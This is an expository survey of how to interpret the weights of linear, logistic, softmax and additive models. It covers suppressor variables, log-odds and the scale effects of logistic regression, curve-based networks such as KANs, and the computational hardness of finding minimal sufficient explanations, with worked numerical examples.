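This guide helps stabilize the weights but doesn't make them true. As α grows, the weights become proportional to the inputs' separate correlations with the target. Each weight thus gradually stops measuring the input's effect with the others held fixed and starts measuring a relationship that ignores the others, and nothing in the data determines where to stop. Sharma and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead look for a small set of inputs that predicts well, but they leave open how best to choose it. Salih and Wang object in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) that medical researchers often want to keep every input because each has its own clinical meaning.

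### Whether linear models are interpretable after all

Several researchers conclude that linear models are not inherently interpretable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) presents suppressors as refuting the view that such models are easy to interpret. Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that no trained model, however simple, can be interpreted unambiguously unless one knows how its training data were generated. In the two-sensor example, the weights (1, −1) remove noise, but if the inputs were independent, the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence.

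Salih and Wang recommend treating linear regression like any complex model when explaining it. Not all their reasons are convincing. For instance, they argue that a linear regression cannot explain an individual case, but the contributions of the inputs do explain it. They more convincingly criticise the usual reading of a weight as the effect of one input "while holding all other independent variables in the model constant". If the inputs always change together, one never changes while the others stay constant.

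One can reply that the weights describe the model faithfully and that the only mistake is reading them as facts about the world. Haufe and colleagues partly agree. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs may only need to know which ones the model uses, but a doctor or a regulator usually needs to know more. Freiesleben and König (2023) similarly complain in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that researchers keep proposing explanation techniques without clarifying what they are for.

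But it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" an input. In the two-sensor example, shuffling the values of x2 among the cases raises the average squared error from 0 to 8, and setting the weight of x2 to zero instead raises it to 4. Wilming and colleagues prove that both of these common tests assign importance to suppressors. The model uses x2 in that sense, but its output is always s, so nobody could work out the value of x2 from it. Editing x2 in the data file changes the output, but if the heartbeat itself becomes stronger, both sensors register the increase and the output stays the same.

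This matters for rules against discrimination because a hiring model may have a weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, either because it exploits the attribute or because it removes the attribute's influence from another input. If x2 were such an attribute, banning it would replace a model whose output is uncorrelated with x2 with one whose output has a correlation of 0.89 with it, since that is the best model that uses only x1. An inspector who checked only for a nonzero weight on x2 would reject the full model and approve the other one.

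Models that agree on all the data but differ elsewhere put the reply to a harder test. Imagine two thermometers in the same room that always showed the same temperature while a network learned to report it. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly:

| Weights | Contributions when both show 20 | Output when both show 20 | Output if the second one breaks and shows 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
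| (0, 1) | 0 and 20 | 20 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 10 and 10 | 20 | 10 |
| (10, −9) | 200 and −180 | 20 | 200 |

The last column supports the reply, because the weights correctly predict what each network will do when a thermometer breaks. Nobody could learn this from the network's behaviour on the training data. An engineer would want to know this about the network with weights of 10 and −9.

The contributions are a problem because the four networks do exactly the same thing as long as both thermometers work, but their weights give four different explanations of why the output is 20. Which explanation we get may depend on chance. When two inputs are always equal, each step of ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Real inputs are rarely identical, but weights that differ greatly along patterns with tiny eigenvalues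 can still fit almost equally well.

The activation pattern is (1, 1) for all four networks. It correctly shows that both thermometers reflect the temperature, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them fails. The weights are suited to exact what-if calculations, including those about unusual inputs, but they are a poor guide to which inputs matter in ordinary cases if those inputs always move together.

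### An attempt to correct nonlinear models

Suppressors also occur in nonlinear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to models that add up a curve for each input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method meant for any nonlinear model.

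PatternLocal starts from an existing kind of explanation, a linear model that imitates the network near one input. It then collects training examples, giving more weight to those close to that input, and calculates the covariance of each input feature with the linear model's output. It divides each covariance by the variance of that output, plus a small number for stability, to get a local activation pattern. The method uses the linear model's output instead of the correct answers because it aims to explain the network, not the task.

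A small example has two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The correct answer is yes if s1 and s2 have the same sign. No single matrix can solve this, but the formula (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) recovers s1 × s2. Near any given case, the best linear imitation has weights proportional to (s2, s1, s1 − s2), so x3 usually gets a nonzero weight. Its covariance with the imitation's output is the variance of d times

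s2 − s1 + (s1 − s2) = 0

and PatternLocal therefore gives x3 no importance.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, so it holds only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs are almost uncorrelated, and the pattern reverts to the weights of the imitation. In the two-sensor example, suppose s and d are normally distributed with the same variances as before, and the neighbourhood is a bell curve. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 10, the importance of x2 is only −0.04 times that of x1, but if the standard deviation is 1, it is −0.8 times, close to the uncorrected −1. A wide neighbourhood also makes the explanation less local, which is a drawback when the network behaves differently in different regions.

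Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 by 64 pixel images in which networks had to recognise simple shapes against a noisy background. In some images, neighbouring pixels had correlated noise, which turned parts of the background into suppressors. In the two nonlinear tasks, PatternLocal placed more of the importance on the shapes than other explanation methods did. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which ignore the network, and sometimes did worse. The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges.

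The researchers tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which a user with real data would not have. The method also needs training examples that resemble the case in question and line up with it, so that a given pixel shows roughly the same thing in each. Medical scans often meet this condition, but ordinary photographs usually don't. The scoring counted only the pixels of the shape or lesion as correct, so if a network used the background to cancel noise, an explanation that showed this would have lost points.

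## An activation function on the output

The exact results so far apply to the score, and they still hold for it when an activation function follows, as in logistic regression. In that case, however, a weight no longer directly gives the change in the number the user sees.

### The slope of the sigmoid

Take a network with one output and let g be the function that turns its score z into the output. A small change in input i then changes the output at the rate

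g′(z) × w_i

where w_i is the input's weight and g′(z) is the slope of g at the current score. If g always rises, raising an input with a positive weight always raises the output, so the signs of the weights keep their meaning. The ratios do too. All inputs share the factor g′(z), so an input with a weight of 4 has four times the effect of an input with a weight of 1, as long as both changes are small. But the factor depends on the score, and so on all the inputs. No weight has a constant effect any more.

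For the sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the slope is

exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z))² = p(1 − p)

because exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)) equals 1 − p. The rate for input i is therefore w_i × p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals a quarter of the weight, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For an input with a weight of 1, a step of one unit has these effects:

| Score | Probability | Increase | Slope before the step |
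|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.881 to 0.953 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.982 to 0.993 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

The first step has about twenty times the effect of the last. The slope only approximates the effect of a whole unit, and for steps this large, the ratio between two weights no longer matches the ratio between their effects. Starting from a score of 0, a weight of 4 raises the probability by 0.482, only about twice as much as a weight of 1 does.

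The effect of one input now also depends on the others. Suppose two inputs can each be 0 or 1, both have a weight of 2, and the offset is −4. Switching x1 on raises the probability by 0.101 if x2 is off and by 0.381 if x2 is on. The score still divides into a contribution of 2 from each input, but the probability can't be divided this way, because the input switched on second seems to matter more.

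Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, give an example with real data. Their logistic regression predicts whether an American adult takes any prescription drug, and it has a weight of 0.0388 per year of age, 0.842 for women and −1.256 for people without health insurance. Together with the offset of −1.205, these weights imply the following:

| Person | Probability at 20 | Effect of one more year | Probability at 60 | Effect of one more year |
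|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured woman | 60% | 0.93 points | 88% | 0.42 points |
| Uninsured man | 16% | 0.51 points | 47% | 0.97 points |

For the woman, the effect of another year shrinks with age, while for the man it grows. The matrix has a single weight for age, which shows neither pattern.

If only the decision matters, the smallest changes and sufficient reasons calculated earlier still apply with the sigmoid, because the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the score is at least 0.

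### Reading weights as changes in log-odds

The usual way to make an input's effect constant again is to undo the sigmoid. The odds of a yes are p / (1 − p), which equals exp(z), so the score is the logarithm of the odds. Raising an input by one unit adds its weight to the log-odds, whatever the other inputs are, and multiplies the odds by exp(w_i), called the odds ratio. In the first table, the step from 0 to 1 raises the odds from 1 to 2.72, and the step from 4 to 5 raises them from 54.6 to 148.4, so both steps multiply the odds by 2.72.

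Odds ratios are also useful in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many yes cases to collect. They might recruit as many patients with a rare disease as people without it. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which changes the offset but not the weights. Norton and Dowd therefore accept odds ratios in such studies, although they advise against them in most others.

Few people think in odds. According to *Log Odds and Ends* (Norton, 2012), readers generally mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, the factor by which the probability itself rises. The two are close when the probability is small, but they diverge once it exceeds about 10%. An odds ratio of 2.72 raises a probability of 1% to 2.7%, but it raises 50% only to 73%.

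In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) checked randomised trials that five major medical journals published in 2008. Of 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio for it. In five of these 24, the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

### Weights that grow when an unrelated input joins

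Someone comfortable with log-odds can still go wrong when comparing the weights of two models. Adding an input that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their weights unchanged in linear regression, but in logistic regression it makes them larger if the new input helps predict the outcome.

A small example shows why. Let x1 be 0 or 1, and let half the cases belong to group A and half to group B, whatever the value of x1. In both groups, x1 has a weight of 1, but the offset is 2 in group A and −2 in group B:

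| | Probability if x1 = 0 | Probability if x1 = 1 | Increase | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 | 1 |
| Group B | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.150 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.111 | 0.45 |

A model learns a weight of 1 for x1 if it receives the group as an input. Otherwise it can only fit the last row, so it learns a weight of 0.45.

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, shows the same effect with artificial data on who goes to university. In these data, intelligence and sex both affect who goes but are uncorrelated. The weight of intelligence is 0.80 when the model leaves out sex and 0.99 when the model includes sex.

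Mood, like Norton and Dowd, explains this by imagining a hidden quantity behind each answer, such as a person's inclination to go to university. It is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the answer is yes if it exceeds zero. Nobody observes this quantity, so its unit is arbitrary. Logistic regression fixes the unit by giving the noise a standard deviation of 1.81 (a variance of 3.29). Whatever the inputs fail to explain counts as noise. When a useful new input explains some of it, the remaining noise must still have a standard deviation of 1.81, so the whole scale stretches, and all the weights with it. Leaving out an uncorrelated input x2 therefore shrinks the weight of x1 by a factor of roughly

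square root of 3.29 / (3.29 + w2² × variance of x2)

In Mood's simulations, x1 had a true weight of 1 and x2 had a variance of 1. When x2 had a weight of 2, leaving it out reduced the estimated weight of x1 to 0.61. The formula gives 0.67 instead because it doesn't account for the change in the shape of the noise.

The shift can be much larger. Norton and Dowd simulated 10,000 cases in which x2 had twice the effect of x1 on the hidden quantity, and then added two more inputs that were independent of both:

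| | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Average effect of x1 on the probability | Average effect of x2 on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two inputs | 0.551 | 1.000 | 0.1085 | 0.1972 |
| With the two inputs | 1.842 | 3.655 | 0.1021 | 0.2025 |

The weights more than tripled, and the odds ratio for x2 rose from 2.7 to 38.7. But x2 has about twice the weight of x1 in both models, so weights can still be compared within one model.

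Comparisons of weights between models are not reliable. Mood imagines a study of regional differences in unemployment that adds education as an input. If the weight of region grows, a researcher used to linear regression might conclude that education was a suppressor, hiding part of region's effect, but the scale of the weights may have stretched instead. If the weight stays the same, the stretching may have offset a drop caused by a real overlap between region and education. Comparisons between countries or years have the same problem, even when the models use identical inputs, because those inputs may explain more in one country or year than in another.

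Mood, as well as Norton and Dowd, recommend average effects on the probability, as in the last two columns. Each is the mean of w_i × p(1 − p) over all cases. Adding an unrelated input barely changes these averages, but they depend on the cases as well as on the matrix, and they can hide large differences between cases. In the example with two groups, the average increase is 0.111, which is wrong for everyone in both groups.

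Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, want to keep odds ratios but calculate them from averaged probabilities. In the same example, this gives an odds ratio of 1.57 whether or not the model includes the group. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, a reply to Mood, defends the conventional reading in many cases. One argument for that reading is that 0.45 is the right weight for predicting the outcome of a person whose group is unknown.

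### Thresholds and outputs that stay at zero

The sigmoid flattens at both ends but keeps rising, so different scores always give different probabilities. Converting a probability to log-odds therefore recovers the score, and doing this for the network's output on each basis vector recovers the whole matrix. With some other activation functions, different scores can give the same output, so the scores can't always be recovered.

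A threshold returns 1 if the score is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Most small changes to the inputs therefore have no effect, while a few switch the output from one value to the other. Raising an input with a positive weight can never change the output from 1 to 0, but the weight no longer determines how much the output changes. Multiplying all the weights and the offset by ten leaves every output the same, so even testing every possible input would not reveal how large the weights are.

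A ReLU on the output suits quantities that cannot be negative, such as rainfall. Take the network

output = max(0, 2 × x1 + x2 − 10)

If x2 is 0, raising x1 from 0 to 5 doesn't change the output, and each unit after that adds 2. If x2 is 4, the output starts to rise when x1 reaches 3. The weight of 2 is x1's effect on the score, but it is x1's effect on the output only where the score is positive, which depends on both inputs.

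Testing one input at a time can therefore be misleading. For the input (4, 0), raising x1 to 5 leaves the output at 0, and so does raising x2 to 2. Doing both raises the output to 2. Methods that multiply each input by the gradient have the same problem, because the gradient is zero wherever the score is negative. Someone who can see the matrix can avoid this by calculating the score, which shows how far the output is from becoming positive and which inputs would make it positive.

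### A curve on every connection

One can also apply the nonlinear functions before the sum instead of after it. Each entry of the matrix then becomes a function of one input. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Trainable back-propagated functional transfer matrices*, define such a matrix and train the functions in it. The score of output k is

z_k = F_k1(x1) + F_k2(x2) + … + b_k

and the ordinary matrix is the special case where every function multiplies its input by a fixed weight. For example:

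| Output | From x1 | From x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (x1 − 2)² | −x2 |
| B | 3 × x1 | max(0, x2 − 5) |

For the input (4, 6), A's score is 4 − 6 = −2 and B's is 12 + 1 = 13. Each score is still a sum with one term per input, so one can list the contributions as before and plot each link on its own.

Curves can represent relationships that weights cannot. A's score is lowest when x1 is 2 and rises on both sides, as a patient's risk might rise when body temperature is too low or too high. With a threshold on the output, two such curves can separate the inside of an ellipse from the outside, whereas two weights can only give a straight boundary.

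The link from x2 to B has no effect while x2 is below 5. Unlike with a ReLU on the output, the point where the effect begins depends on x2 alone, so a reader can find it in the plot of that one link. Cai and colleagues say that such a connection can "sleep". They also describe "dead" connections, which become zero for every input value, so the link is in effect removed.

Their experiments don't show how well such a matrix works alone. They tried 20 kinds of function on MNIST and mostly reached between 96% and 98% accuracy, but the networks had one hidden layer. The curves connected the pixels to 128 hidden units, and an ordinary matrix connected those units to the digits.

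Falkenberg (2026), in *Edge-Centric Adaptive Neural Activation via Parametric Tanh Functions*, also uses two layers. Each connection has the curve

δ + α tanh(βx + γ)

where tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. The four trained numbers are δ, α, β and γ. The curve rises if α and β have the same sign, falls if they have opposite signs, and levels off at both ends. This network classified 95.6% of the MNIST images correctly, compared with 91.7% for two layers of ordinary weights. If those two layers had no activation function between them, as the low accuracy suggests, they amounted to a single matrix, and the comparison mixes the benefit of the curves with that of a second layer. Behind layers that had already extracted features from the images, the curves gave no improvement.

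Statisticians have used the one-output version, called a generalized additive model, since the 1980s. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) presents a recent example, SparXnet, which is designed to use only a few inputs. Each of its curves is a small neural network that receives a weighted average of all the inputs. A softmax produces the weights, and as training pushes one of them close to 1, the curve comes to depend on a single input. On six data sets, including ones on heart disease and credit risk, SparXnet was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network or more accurate.

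### Reading a curve instead of a number

With a curve instead of a weight, the effect of changing an input depends on where it starts as well as how far it moves. Moving x1 from a to b still changes the score by exactly F(b) − F(a), whatever the other inputs are. Ledent and Liu imagine a model of heart disease whose curve for blood pressure rises sharply at 120 mm Hg. A single weight would spread that rise evenly over all pressures and hide the threshold.

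Only differences in height along a curve are meaningful, because adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every score the same. In Falkenberg's formula, for example, the values of δ on all the links into one output add up to a single offset. To make plots comparable, one can subtract each curve's average over the data from that curve and add it to the offset.

Correlated inputs cause more trouble with curves than with weights. For the two thermometers that always agree, any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data. With curves, the first can have any shape, as long as the second compensates for it. A curve can also take almost any shape where there are few cases, while a weight applies the same slope everywhere.

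If a sigmoid follows the sum, the curves add up to log-odds, which can be the quantity the reader wants. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) compares Pythia and Herwig, two programs that simulate particle collisions. It uses a single-layer Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which has a trained curve on every connection. The network receives eight measurements of a simulated collision and estimates how much more likely one program is than the other to produce it. Because the curves add up to the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, the exponential of each curve is a separate factor in the ratio.

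Chattopadhyay could therefore switch the curves on and off in all 256 combinations without retraining. In the first stage of the simulation, the programs differ mainly in how many particles they produce in each jet, a narrow spray of particles. Once the simulation combines these particles into heavier ones, the mass and shape of the jets matter more. The curve for the number of particles, learned in the first stage, could still help correct for the difference later, but the curves for shape were less reliable and those for jet mass were limited by a lack of data.

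Eight curves fit on one page, but larger networks have far too many to fit. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with 884,736 curves. The examples the paper plots are smooth and easy to inspect, and four basic patterns account for 99.9% of the variation among the curves. But every curve is a mixture of the same six functions, so the curves would look almost as simple with any weights, even untrained ones.

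The type of curve also affects how hard it is to compute a smallest sufficient reason. This is still easy if one can calculate the lowest value of each curve. For a yes decision, one ranks the inputs by how far each curve's current value lies above its lowest and holds the top ones fixed, much as with weights. *Additive Models Explained* proves that this takes polynomial time for splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces. If the inputs are continuous and each curve is a neural network, the problem is at least as hard as any in coNP, because even a network with one input can have an enormous number of bends. If each input has only a few possible values, one can evaluate its curve at all of them, so the type of curve no longer matters.

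### Interactions between inputs

No choice of curves lets one input change the effect of another on the score. Suppose that a network should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to

F1(0) + F1(1) + F2(0) + F2(1) + 2b

and the scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same number. The first sum would have to be negative and the second zero or more, which is impossible. For inputs that are always 0 or 1, curves offer no advantage at all, since a straight line passes through any two points.

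Whether inputs interact also depends on the function applied after the sum. The area of a rectangle is its length times its width, so an extra metre of width adds more area to a long rectangle than to a short one. A network can still compute the area from a sum if both curves are logarithms and the output function is the exponential, because exp(log length + log width) equals length times width. The inputs don't interact in the score, log length + log width, so the interaction in the output comes from the exponential.

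One remedy is to add a function for each pair of inputs, and each function can be drawn as a coloured map. A patient reader could look through the 28 maps for eight inputs, but not the 306,936 maps for 784 pixels.

*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) instead adds up several additive models, each with its own trained output function. Two are enough for a product, since

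x1 × x2 = (x1 + x2)² / 4 − (x1 − x2)² / 4

and each square is an output function applied to a sum. More of them can represent interactions among many inputs. But plotting the curves inside them no longer shows what x1 does, because its effect passes through two different output functions. The method therefore splits the finished model into an average effect for each input, a further effect for each pair and so on. These averages treat the inputs as independent, so if the inputs are correlated, they include combinations that never occur in the data.

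## Several outputs that compete

A matrix with ten rows is harder to read if the ten outputs affect one another. Suppose a photo may show a cat, a dog, both or neither, and the network applies a separate sigmoid to each animal's score. The row for dogs then does not affect the probability of a cat, so one can read each row on its own.

Such rows also don't affect each other during training. The total error is a sum with one part per output, and each part depends only on that output's row, so the best row for each output is the same as if it were trained alone. Ten independent outputs take about ten times as long to read as one, but no row becomes harder to understand.

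A softmax removes this independence because its probabilities must sum to one. An output's probability can fall even when its score rises, if another output's score rises more.

### Weights without a zero point

Take any list of numbers v and add it to every row of W. Each score rises by the same amount, s = v·x, and the probability of output k becomes

exp(z_k + s) / (sum of exp(z_j + s)) = exp(s) exp(z_k) / (exp(s) × sum of exp(z_j)) = p_k

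The factor exp(s) cancels, so no probability changes for any input. In the toy network, for example, these three versions of the column for x1 are equivalent:

| Column of x1 | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Plus 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Minus 3 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

Judging by the signs of its weights, x1 counts for A and B but against C in the original, for all three outputs in the next version, and against all three in the last. A single weight therefore has no absolute meaning under a softmax, and only the differences between weights in the same column matter. A's weight exceeds B's by 1 in every version.

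Training doesn't necessarily determine which version we get. As mentioned in the comparison of the two MNIST matrices, the loss for one image changes with the weight from input i to output k at the rate (p_k − t_k) × x_i. The probabilities p_k and the correct answers t_k each sum to one, so for each input these rates sum to zero over all outputs. If each training step changes the weights in proportion to these rates, each column's sum keeps its random starting value. A penalty on the squared weights does select one version, because the version whose columns each have a mean of zero has the smallest sum of squares.

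### When a positive weight lowers a probability

The slope of the softmax shows how a probability responds to an input. The logarithm of output k's probability is

log p_k = z_k − log(sum of exp(z_j))

When input i rises, z_k changes at the rate w_ki. The last term changes at the rate

m_i = sum of p_j × w_ji over all outputs j

which is the average weight in the column of input i, with each output counted in proportion to its current probability. The probability itself therefore changes at the rate

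p_k × (w_ki − m_i)

and an output gains only if its weight is above this average.

For the input (1, 1, 0), the toy network gives probabilities of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, so m_1 is 0.488 × 2 + 0.488 × 1 − 0.024 × 1 = 1.44. B's weight for x1 is +1, which is positive but below m_1, so raising x1 lowers B's probability. When x1 rises from 1 to 2, the scores change from (2, 2, −1) to (4, 3, −2), and B's probability falls from 0.488 to 0.268.

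For other inputs, the same weight raises B's probability. With x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, it does both:

| x1 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

At first C is the most likely output, and raising x1 makes B more likely as C becomes less likely. Later A is the main alternative, and raising x1 further makes B less likely. Only the largest and smallest weights in a column have effects with a fixed direction, because the average weight always lies between them. Raising x1 always makes A more likely and C less likely, but its effect on B depends on the other inputs. In a column with ten different weights, eight have effects that can change direction, as B's does.

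The order of the weights is more reliable than their signs. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proves that when one input changes, the probabilities are multiplied by factors that have the same order as the changes in the scores. In the example with the input (1, 1, 0), raising x1 by one multiplies A's probability by 1.50, B's by 0.55 and C's by 0.07, the same order as the weights in the column (2, 1, −1).

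### Comparing two rows

The effect of an input becomes constant again if we compare two outputs and ignore the rest. Dividing one softmax probability by another removes the sum they share and leaves

log(p_k / p_j) = (w_k − w_j)·x + b_k − b_j

A softmax network thus contains an ordinary logistic regression for every pair of outputs, with the difference between their rows as its weights. For A against B, the weights are (1, −1, −1). Each one-unit increase in x1 multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.72, whatever the input.

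The exact methods for a single score also apply to these differences. For the input (2, 0, 1), A leads B by 1 and C by 3. The absolute differences between the rows sum to 3 for A and B and to 6 for A and C. If each input can change by at most e, B can tie A once e reaches 1/3, and C can once e reaches 1/2, so the smallest e that can produce a tie is 1/3.

Comparing outputs in pairs is difficult because there are so many pairs. Ten outputs have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and 50,000 outputs have about 1.25 billion. Nine differences are enough to calculate the other 36, but a reader who wants to see why the network scores a 3 above an 8 still has to look at the difference for that pair. In a single case, comparing the winner with the runner-up is often enough. A description of the whole network can't be limited to one pair in this way, although a singular value decomposition may summarize many rows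 with a few patterns.

One way to avoid the pairs is to centre the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row. This turns the column (2, 1, −1) into (1.33, 0.33, −1.67), and all equivalent versions of the matrix give the same result. But centring compares each weight with the plain average of its column, while the slope uses the average weighted by probability. For the input (1, 1, 0), C has almost no probability but counts as much as A or B in the plain average, so B's centred weight is positive even though B's probability falls.

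Centred weights also depend on outputs that hardly matter. Suppose the toy network had a fourth output with a weight of 6 for x1 and an offset so low that it almost never won. The probabilities of A, B and C would stay almost the same, but their centred weights for x1 would become 0, −1 and −3.

### Measuring everything against one output

Another common way to avoid the pairs is to choose one output as a base and subtract its row from all the others. Zhang and colleagues, who studied additive models with several outputs, show how this can mislead experts. The curves in these models can vary even more freely than weights, because adding the same function of an input to all of that input's curves doesn't change the probabilities. They draw six models with one input and three outputs that all make the same predictions, although the curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate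 in a third.

Their main example uses records of nearly four million US births in 2011. The model has twelve outputs: survival, ten causes of death and all other causes. With survival as the base, all eleven curves for causes of death fell as birthweight rose from 0 to 3,000 grams. A medical expert who saw the plots asked why the risk didn't differ more between causes.

The curves showed how likely each cause of death was relative to survival, which is less likely at low birthweights. In an invented example, 50% of the smallest infants survive and 0.08% die in accidents, compared with 99% and 0.10% of larger infants. The ratio of accidental deaths to survival is then higher for the smallest infants, even though a smaller share of them die in accidents. After Zhang and colleagues corrected the curves, they showed a lower risk of accidental death for the smallest infants. The risk of dying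 from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms. Medical experts confirmed the corrected patterns.

The correction must meet two requirements, which the paper calls axioms. First, a curve must never slope in the opposite direction to the average change in its output's log-probability across all cases with that input value. Second, the chosen set of curves must have the smallest squared slopes and jumps of all equivalent sets. To meet both, the method adds the same function to all the curves of an input, which leaves the predictions unchanged. At each input value, it first centres the slopes and then shifts them only as far as needed to correct any that have the wrong direction.

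The method also works on an ordinary matrix, as the toy network shows. When x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, as in the table above, B's probability peaks at an x1 of about 1.23. Below that value, the centred weights (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) have the right signs. Above it, B's slope must not be positive, and the smallest shift that ensures this gives slopes of (1, 0, −2). The line for B therefore rises up to the peak and is flat beyond it.

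A flat line is better than one that keeps rising, but it still hides B's drop from 0.259 to 0.119 between x1 = 2 and x1 = 3. The first axiom rules out a slope in the wrong direction but permits a slope of zero. The weights have also become bent lines whose shape depends on the cases used for the averages. If an input raises an output's probability in half the cases and lowers it in the rest, one line cannot show both effects.

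### Reasons that must hold against every rival

Competing outputs also make it harder to explain a decision by a sufficient reason. For a yes-or-no model, Barceló and colleagues showed that one can find a smallest sufficient reason by sorting the inputs by importance. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) explains why sorting is enough. The task resembles packing a knapsack, which is hard in general, but here every input adds the same amount to the reason's size, so one can always take the most useful remaining input next.

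With several rivals, an input can be useful against one and useless against another. Consider a network with three inputs that can each be 0 or 1:

| Output | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Weight of x3 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| Dog | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the input (1, 1, 1), the cat wins by 15 to 7 to 7. Its lead over the dog is 7 × x1 + 3 × x3 − 2, and its lead over the bird is 7 × x2 + 3 × x3 − 2. Holding some inputs fixed and setting the others to their least favourable values gives these leads:

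| Inputs held fixed | Lowest lead over the dog | Lowest lead over the bird | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 | No |
| x1 | 5 | −2 | No |
| x2 | −2 | 5 | No |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| x1 and x2 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The smallest sufficient reason is x3 alone, but sorting the inputs by importance doesn't find it. The most important input is x1 against the dog and x2 against the bird. Adding up each input's importance against both gives 7 for x1, 7 for x2 and 6 for x3, so x3 comes last.

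*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) describes this problem for linear classifiers with any number of outputs. Checking a given set is still easy, because it only requires calculating the lowest lead over each rival. One can also easily find a set from which nothing can be dropped by starting with all the inputs and removing them one at a time while every lead stays positive. But the result depends on the order of removal. In the example, removing x3 first leaves x1 and x2, neither of which can then be removed.

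Finding a smallest set is NP-hard in general. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove this for classifiers that compare an input with stored examples, and their idea carries over to a single matrix. Take a road map and look for the fewest junctions such that every road has a chosen junction at one of its ends. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Now build a network with one input per junction, and let all inputs be 0 in the case to be explained. The winning output always scores 0. Each road between junctions u and v gets a rival output with the score

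x_u + x_v − 1.5

This rival can reach 0.5 and win when both inputs are free, but it scores at most −0.5 and loses if either is held at 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets of junctions that cover every road, so a fast method for finding the smallest one would also solve the vertex cover problem.

That construction needs many outputs, but three are enough if the weights can be very large numbers. Suppose fixing input i adds a_i to the lead over one rival output and M − a_i to the lead over the other, for a large number M. Increasing a_i then widens the first lead by the same amount that it narrows the second. With suitable offsets, k inputs suffice only if their a_i values add up to one exact total. Finding k numbers with a given total is a version of the subset-sum problem and is also NP-complete.

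The smallest change that changes the decision is still easy to find, because only one other output has to overtake the winner. One can sort the inputs separately for each competing output and keep the smallest change found. In the example, flipping x1 and x3 changes the output from cat to dog. Finding the smallest change that leads to a particular output is hard in general, because that output has to overtake all the others.

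Combining linear models in other ways can make even checking hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models that each give a yes-or-no answer and then vote. Even with two such models, checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Reversing a vote can require both models to change their answers for the same input, so one can't work out the worst case for each model separately. When outputs compete through their scores, a single rival is enough to reverse the decision, so one can check each rival separately.

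Hoarau and colleagues tested several orders of removal on real data. The numbers are the average sizes of the sets that remained:

| Data | Outputs | Inputs | Removing inputs in their original order | Removing the least useful inputs first | Keeping the narrowest lead as large as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines | 3 | 13 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Digits | 10 | 64 | 37.6 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| Features from an image network | 3 | 512 | 434 | 372 | 354 |

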